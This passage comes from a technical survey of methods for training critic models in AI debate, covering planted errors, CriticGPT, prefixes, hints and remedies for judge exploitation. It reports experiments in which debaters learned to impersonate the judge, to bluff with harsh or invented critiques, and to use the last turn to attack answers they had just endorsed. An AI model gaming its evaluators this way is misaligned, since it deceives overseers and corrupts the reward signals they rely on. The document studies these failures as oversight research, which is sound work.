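Imitation followed by reinforcement learning improved maths but worsened everything else. A critic might similarly get better at the objections in its examples and worse at others. LUFFY avoided most of the loss outside maths. It also worked on a set of hard problems where ordinary reinforcement learning had failed completely, with the Llama model's reward falling to zero. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports a similar recovery from failure in agents that search for information, using only a handful of expert examples in the updates.

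A human critique, like an archived one, fits only one answer, so trainers have to keep giving the critic stored false answers while the proposer moves on to new ones. The judge also scores the human critique, and if the judge rejects a correct but badly explained refutation, training pushes the critic away from that refutation. Weighted updates can also be unstable, and in Setlur and colleagues' runs they had much higher gradient variance than ordinary training.

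### Starting partway through a critique

Setlur and colleagues' own method, PrefixRL, never trains the model to imitate the demonstration. They cut each correct solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and the model continued from each of the resulting prefixes. They trained the model only on the text it wrote itself. A quarter of the training problems had no prefix.

In the earlier comparison of trees with separate critiques, the critic rarely looked in the right place and recognised the error only half the time when it did, so eight critiques had a 3.9% chance of finding the refutation. If a human critique has already led the critic to the right place, eight continuations have a 99.6% chance of finding it.

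Starting the critic partway through a debate can also make a long sequence of choices learnable. In the debate over how many primes lie below a bound, a critic choosing at random must make 20 correct choices in a row to win. If a person records one winning path, the critic can start after the 19th choice, where it has an even chance of winning. Once it has learned the last choice, it can start after the 18th, and so on back to the beginning. Each stage takes a few tries, whereas finding the whole path by chance takes about a million. Setlur and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for specially constructed tasks.

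The gain is lost if the critic performs well only when someone has written its opening. In the maths experiments, the accuracy gained by training only on problems with prefixes mostly carried over to the same problems without them, though this took longer when the prefixes were very long. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning by 12 percentage points on single attempts, with the same total compute. The prefixes came from the model's own solutions, which it sampled repeatedly until one was correct. If only one critique in a million were correct, finding each one this way would take a million samples on average, so paying a person to write it may be cheaper.

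Other methods adjust how much help the model gets. *BREAD* (2025) runs a binary search for a short piece of an expert solution that brings the model's success rate into a chosen range. *POPE* (2026) trains on equal numbers of problems with and without a partial solution and reports that models gradually learn to solve hard problems unaided.

### Hints that trainers withdraw

A hint leaves the whole critique to the critic but points it in a useful direction, for example by telling it to compare quotations with their sources. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a maths method, the model first makes K attempts alone. If they fail, it makes K_g more with a hint. The chance of at least one success is

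1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^K_g

where p is the success rate without the hint and s is the rate with it. Suppose the critic makes four attempts of each kind, with p at one in a million and s at 20%. Its chance of finding the refutation is 59%, compared with 0.0008% for eight attempts alone.

The method makes the hint one level stronger when every unaided attempt fails and one level weaker if any succeeds. With four unaided attempts, the hints tend to weaken once each attempt has more than about a 16% chance of success. This rule suits maths problems, whose difficulty stays fixed. In debate, a proposer's lies become subtler as it trains, so a critic that catches the early, obvious lies could lose its hints before the harder ones appear, although the rule would restore them after enough failures. A critic may also learn that a hint means the answer is false, which giving similar hints for true answers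 would prevent.

### How planted errors work

In the travel claim, a trainer would take the correct £480 answer, delete the word "full" from the quoted rule, change the total to £560 and record that step 1 misquotes the policy. To score a critique, a person or a model checks whether it names the recorded flaw. A complaint about hotel prices gets no credit, even if it would have persuaded the judge. Trainers can therefore reward refutations without rewarding critiques that exploit the judge. They can also measure how often the critic finds the planted flaw, and show it the original answer to see whether it objects to that too.

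In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of training a model on human-written critiques. They trained a model on human-written summaries, had people critique the model's summaries, and trained a new model on both sets of data. People then judged whether the new model's critiques were helpful, and these judgments became further training data. All of the training was supervised.

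To test the critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberately subtle flaw and to record the flaw. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The model's critiques were still less helpful than human ones. The study also found no clear sign that the gap between recognising a flawed answer and explaining the flaw was shrinking in larger models. A model whose critiques miss many flaws may therefore still be able to recognise them, and training might bring out that ability.

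### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors on a larger scale to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. They collected data in three steps:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this.
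3. The contractor ranked three AI critiques together with the bug description from the first step.

A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on it. Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable, because raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

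CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT did.

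But CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as the model's own critiques and contained fewer invented bugs.

A longer list of comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. If each comment has a 10% chance of naming the real bug and a 15% chance of naming an invented one, a list of two comments will include the real bug 19% of the time and an invented one 28% of the time. With five comments, the figures are 41% and 56%.

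McAleese and colleagues used a beam search to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. The search forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and samples four such critiques. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, extends each in four ways with another quotation, and repeats until it has 28 critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

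reward-model score + c × number of quoted passages

A higher c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. In debate, that would depend on whether the judge believes invented bugs, since a judge that does would reward the critic for them.

### Critics and planted errors since 2024

Later work has trained critics by reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a few selected examples from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic trained only by imitation missed errors that it found after reinforcement learning, but these examples cannot show how often this happens. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used no human critiques. Its model saw two of its own solutions to a maths problem, often with conflicting answers, and was rewarded for a correct final answer. This improved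 both its solo accuracy and its results in cooperative debates, where several copies try to agree. The method depends on an answer checker, which debate training is meant to do without.

Models can also plant the errors. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both plants bugs in software and repairs them, and tests check its work. When simply told to plant a bug, the model mostly made superficial one-line changes that taught the repairer little. Training worked better when the model kept planting new bugs than when it used only old ones. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained the planter by reinforcement learning. In one example, a stronger teacher model repaired the untrained planter's bug in one of four attempts and the trained planter's bug in all four. The student model repaired the trained planter's bug in two attempts, so it could learn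 from the teacher's repairs.

### Errors unlike the planted ones

Planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes on its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained small models to spot and correct them. One model recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but 8% of errors from a model trained on clean solutions. For another model on multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%.

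The planted mistakes in multiplication were reasonably well chosen. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted versions of a step, the exact natural error was among them in at least 95% of cases. The models had apparently learned to recognise planted errors by their context, and natural errors occur in different contexts. These models checked their own reasoning and were trained only by supervised learning, so a critic trained by reinforcement learning on someone else's answers might do better.

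Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a model that repaired bugs planted by another model kept improving on those bugs. Its performance on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, especially on bugs written by people. The paper addressed this by tying both models to collections of realistic bugs. *BugPilot* (2025) instead asked coding agents to add features to software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. These bugs made more efficient training data than deliberate ones. For debate, the closest equivalent would be false answers that the proposer gave without being told to, on questions with known answers.

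Few studies have tested critics on kinds of error missing from their training examples. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, even though ChatGPT sometimes mentioned them. When Wu and colleagues planted only illegal moves in Sudoku, leaving out moves that are legal but not yet justified, the models did not learn to correct errors at all. However, CriticGPT found problems in general assistant answers after training on code, which is some evidence that critics can find kinds of error they were not trained on.

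None of these experiments removed one kind of error from otherwise successful training data to see whether the critic could still find it. A simple test would be to plant miscalculations, missing cases and false premises in the training data, but no misquotations, and measure how often the critic finds misquotations before and after training.

### Refutations that people could not find

People can write only the refutations they can think of, which limits what a critic can learn from human-written critiques. Planting errors loosens this limit because the person who plants a flaw can explain it without having to find it. A contractor who deletes a line of code can say exactly what is wrong, even if they would never notice the missing line in someone else's program. The critic then trains on flaws that human reviewers usually miss.

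CriticGPT also found natural flaws that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered it that much for 6% of answers rated flawless. Part of the difference may be because the critiques swayed reviewers, and CriticGPT had also selected the answers most likely to be flawed.

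These results show that a critic can be more thorough than the people it learned from. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. A person who knew the library and took longer could probably have written the same objections.

Results were worse on harder programs. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to competition problems to find wrong ones that people struggled to tell from right ones. An early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help people choose the correct solution. The researchers suspect this was because finding the solutions took many samples, while the critic had only one attempt at each. A proposer in debate training also gets many attempts to find an answer the critic can't refute, so this experiment resembles debate more closely than the ordinary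 code reviews do.

Training can also move a seeded model away from its examples. On one maths problem, Setlur and colleagues' model initially used a theorem from the supplied prefixes in about 90% of its continuations. Training gradually shifted it towards another theorem, which had initially appeared in under 2% of them. But ordinary sampling would readily find a strategy used almost 2% of the time, so the result doesn't show that seeding one kind of refutation helps a critic find another that it would write once in a million attempts.

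### Costs

Expert time is the largest cost. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study typically spent 50 minutes on a critique. At that rate, 10,000 critiques would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Lawyers or scientists would cost more per hour, and debate is meant for questions where few people can write the critiques. Planted errors also go out of date. McAleese and colleagues twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool, because a new version might easily catch a bug that an old one missed.

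Models can plant errors much faster than people can, but the errors are more likely to drift away from realistic ones. Three rounds of training in *SWE-growth* used about 98 million tokens to plant bugs and have the student and teacher try to repair them.

Imitation also teaches the critic to favour the kinds of objection that people usually raise. If the examples contain vague complaints 20 times as often as checks of quotations, the critic starts with the same ratio. A KL penalty for moving away from that starting critic then tends to preserve the ratio. Trainers can rebalance the examples, but only for kinds of objection they already know are too rare.

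## Whether narrow search or the judge is the obstacle

The techniques described so far try to put more refutations in front of the judge. But a wider search also finds more arguments that exploit the judge, and training reinforces whatever wins. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment worry that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. If that happens to a critic, searching more widely could make debate training worse.

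### Exploits and refutations in the same update

Suppose critiques of a false answer earn an average reward of 0.3. One exploit, a confident claim that the answer contains a fatal flaw, makes up 5% of the critic's output and earns 0.9. A refutation makes up 0.1% and earns 0.7. The expected push that training gives each one is its share of the samples multiplied by the amount its reward beats the average:

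- Exploit: 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.03
- Refutation: 0.001 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.0004

The push towards the exploit is 75 times larger. A technique that made both critiques ten times as common would multiply both pushes by ten and leave the ratio at 75.

That calculation holds the average reward at 0.3, an assumption that favours the refutation. If the exploit made up 50% of the output, the average would rise to about 0.59 and the ratio to about 140. Once the exploit made up about 68%, the average would pass 0.7, and training would start to push the critic away from the refutation.

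Exploits also tend to work on more answers than refutations, which fit one answer or one family of errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their maths problems, models rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. Models rewarded by a judge showed a much smaller gap. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. An exploit can therefore earn reward on nearly every answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that exploits tied to a form of answer spread beyond the training set, while exploits tied to one answer do not.

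### When a wider search helps

Over many updates, the starting shares matter less than the win rates. Under the natural policy gradient, a critique's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average. The average cancels when two critiques are compared, so

share of refutation / share of exploit = (starting ratio) × exp((R_ref − R_exp) t)

where R_ref and R_exp are the two rewards and t is the amount of training. The table starts the exploit at 5% and changes the other numbers.

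| Refutation's reward | Exploit's reward | Refutation's starting share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1% | Exploit starts 50 times as common, and its lead grows |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1% | Exploit starts 5 times as common, and its lead grows |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1% | Refutation catches up at t = 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1% | Refutation catches up at t = 8 |

A wider search therefore helps most when the judge prefers the refutation and the critic rarely produces it. If the judge prefers the exploit, making the refutation more common only delays the point at which the exploit dominates. Raising only the refutation's share of the output to 7.5% would make the first training updates push about equally toward each, but the exploit's share would still grow proportionally faster.

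Planted errors avoid the problem, because the score does not depend on the judge.

Evidence from training without a critic supports both parts of this reasoning. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small maths model against AI judges that accept certain worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. For each trick, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The first trick to take over had the highest product in all 12 of the main runs in which a trick took over. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six. Whenever a second trick later displaced the first, the judge accepted it more often and the model was still producing it.

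The starting model almost never produced these tricks unprompted, so the researchers added them to its training data beforehand. Without this step, no trick took over within 300 training steps. A technique that makes all rare critiques more common could likewise make it possible for training to find exploits.

The tricks took over only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only attempt in its group to earn any reward. A critic is in a similar position when it can't refute a false answer.

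### Debate training with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that a critic can improve training even when the judge is easy to exploit. A model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition, and the judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out ones. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

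| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

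Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted, because without true answers, trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point. They also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

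In runs without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, even though nobody was training the judge. In runs with a critic, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but did not learn this impersonation.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed in those runs, and they now think a critic will exploit the judge unless trainers restrict it.

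The failure of frozen critics is some evidence that the critic's search matters too. *No More Stale Feedback*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, describes a similar problem in training agents, whose errors change as they learn until a fixed critic's feedback is no longer useful. But a critic that trains alongside the proposer also gets better at persuading the judge, so comparing it with a frozen critic doesn't show whether better search or better persuasion made the difference.

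### Knowing that an answer is false and proving it

The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better. They trained only the critic, on solutions from a frozen model, and used the true answers to set its reward in two ways. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the true verdict after reading its argument, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too hard to change.

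The critic's success at classifying answers does not show that it could find refutations. In the earlier travel claim, a critic could independently calculate that the total should be £480, and so classify £560 as wrong, without identifying the word missing from the quoted policy.

The two versions differ in more than the judge. The second gave a noisier reward and required the critic to convince the judge that true answers were true, which a critic in an ordinary debate never has to do.

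Showing the judge refutations that are known to be correct would separate the two obstacles. Suppose the judge rejects 27% of false answers and 20% of true ones during training, and that any critique other than a refutation leads to rejection 20% of the time. If h is the hit rate and a is how often the judge rejects a false answer after reading a known refutation, then

0.27 = 0.20 + h (a − 0.20)

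Trainers can measure a with planted errors, then solve for h.

| Rejections after a known refutation (a) | Implied hit rate (h) | Rejections if the critic always refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |

In the first row, the critic rarely finds the refutation, and a wider search could raise the rejection rate from 27% to as much as 90%. In the second, the critic usually finds it but the judge usually ignores it, so even a perfect search would raise the rate by only three points. Kenton and colleagues did not measure a, so their results are consistent with either row.

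### Bluffing critics and more accurate proposers

In another team's smaller debate-training experiment, reported informally in 2026, the critic misled the judge, but the proposer still improved. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters on competition maths problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In one format, the proposer and critic each spoke once, and in a longer one, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. With this judge, the proposer's accuracy rose in both formats and ended between the accuracy of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers.

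During the same training, the critic learned to criticize every solution harshly, correct or not. In the longer format, it learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

A proposer can improve under such a judge as long as true answers still do slightly better than false ones. If the critic wins 95% of the votes against a false answer and 90% against a true one, the proposer scores 0.05 for the false answer and 0.10 for the true one. Training still favours true answers, but the noise in eight votes can easily hide a difference of 0.05, and the difference disappears if the exploit becomes equally effective against both.

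These results come from one random seed and a fairly easy set of problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, which they think is why the team weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. The model Kenton and colleagues used had more to learn from both roles. The team also let critiques run to 768 tokens, nearly four times the longest limit Kenton and colleagues used, which may have left more room for bluster.

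Whether the bluster matters depends on what trainers want. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie as long as the proposer's first answer is correct, but lying would be a failure in a debater that also has to write honest critiques once deployed.

### A failure with a strong judge

A weak judge explains little of Guan and Hou's negative result. Their prover broke claims about a long passage into subclaims, the estimator rated them, and the prover chose which one to pursue next. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the final subclaim several times, and the result was settled by majority vote. The prover and estimator were copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained for up to 100 iterations.

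Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed it. These results fit poorly with Guan and Hou's description of agents that learned to exploit the estimator. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear improvement, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

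A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests a simpler explanation. The prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put their probabilities near 50%. A strong checker can verify such a subclaim correctly and still give a reward that carries almost no information about the original answer.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not due to scale alone, though they list model size, computing power, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in breaking down claims among their limitations. The experiment shows that a strong checker is not enough when the debaters can't write a coherent argument. It gives little evidence on whether a wider search would help debaters that can.

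### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict whether a critic is useful, without training any models. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared this setup with one in which a proposer argued for its answer unopposed. The score averaged how well the judge did on correct answers and on incorrect ones, so a judge could not score well by accepting everything.

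The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by getting the judge to reject more wrong answers, and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For one judge, 67% to 82% of correct verdicts involved real checking without a critic, compared with 16% to 31% with one. Because both problems occurred together, these five pairings can't show which mattered more.

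*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds maths problems, gives reason for caution even about the successes. One judge that had gained from debate identified 87.5% of the relevant cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers conclude that the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without scrutiny much of the time.

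Their critic could agree with the proposer and had no reward for winning, so deferring to it usually helped the judge. But a critic in debate training always gains from a rejection. A judge that deferred to it would reject true answers as readily as false ones, and training would not favour refutations over bluffs. One reader of the post objected that the set-up is more like a grader with extra help than a debate, and the researchers accepted that it is not adversarial.

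### Word limits

Word limits are the remedy with the best evidence. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. This stopped the critic from dominating, except occasionally at 150 words, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic also became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

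A length limit restricts which refutations the critic can explain, but not how widely it searches, because its private reasoning can be any length. The critic can point out a misquotation in one sentence, but it may need several hundred words to explain a flaw that shows up only in a worked counterexample. Training then rewards a short bluff over a long refutation that the critic has to cut down. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

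### Penalties for spurious critiques

Trainers could also subtract reward when a critique is groundless. The team whose critic learned to condemn every solution suggested a large penalty for critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, but did not report testing it. Telling the critic to be honest is not enough. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in their main prompt to confirm correct solutions, but after training it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

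Suppose a check flags the exploit as spurious 60% of the time and the refutation 10% of the time, and each flag reduces the critic's reward by 0.6. The exploit's average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.54 and the refutation's from 0.7 to 0.64. The refutation now has the higher reward, so it would eventually overtake the exploit. Any penalty above 0.4 has this effect.

The penalty discourages uncertain objections. Suppose the critic tries a new kind of objection that is right one time in 20, and that its failed objections win no votes and get flagged 60% of the time. Its average reward is about −0.31, so the critic does better by saying nothing. The penalty therefore works against novelty bonuses and archives, which are meant to preserve unproven objections.

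Penalizing spurious critiques also requires someone to decide which ones are spurious. The proposer would object to all of them, and a critique that fools the judge once may fool it again. Trainers can apply the penalty reliably only where they already know whether there is an error, as with planted errors and their unaltered originals. Allowing draws, another way to let the critic back down, did no better than the baseline in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

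### Further rounds

A reply lets the proposer expose a critic's bluff. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. This judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The reply made no difference when the judge was not weakened.

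The quality of the arguments did not improve in the same way. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Elasky and colleagues found that replies barely changed verdicts in the pairings where debate helped, but they did not train the debaters, so their critics had not learned to bluff.

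The order of turns may matter more than their number. In a longer debate, the bluffing critic had the last word and used it to denounce solutions it had just endorsed. Giving the proposer the last word removes this tactic, but the critic then can't answer a misleading reply to a true refutation. The team suggested simultaneous final statements as a compromise. Extra turns also give the critic less practice. Kenton and colleagues choose the turn to train at random, so adding a reply cuts the critic's share of training from a half to a third.

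### Better judges

A better judge raises the refutation's reward relative to the exploit's without restricting the critic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems against judges of different sizes, with no critic. Late in the training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of the wrong answers, a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 86%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47%. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69).

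A judge's size alone doesn't reliably predict how easily it is fooled, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely. Accuracy on ordinary answers can also mislead. Of two judges that Lyu and colleagues compared, the more accurate one was fooled by a trick in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run. Trainers choosing a judge for debate would do better to test how often it accepts the bluffs their critic already produces.

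Using several judges helps only where their weaknesses differ. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that doubts shared by all the judges remain when they are combined into a jury. Kenton and colleagues go further and hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something else is added to training to prevent this. They propose debate as one such addition.

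A critic also helps less when the judge is stronger. The experiment with the bluffing critic included a test with a judge as strong as the debaters. That judge was nearly perfect at the start of training, and the results with and without a critic were hard to tell apart. Debate, however, is meant for questions on which no such judge exists.
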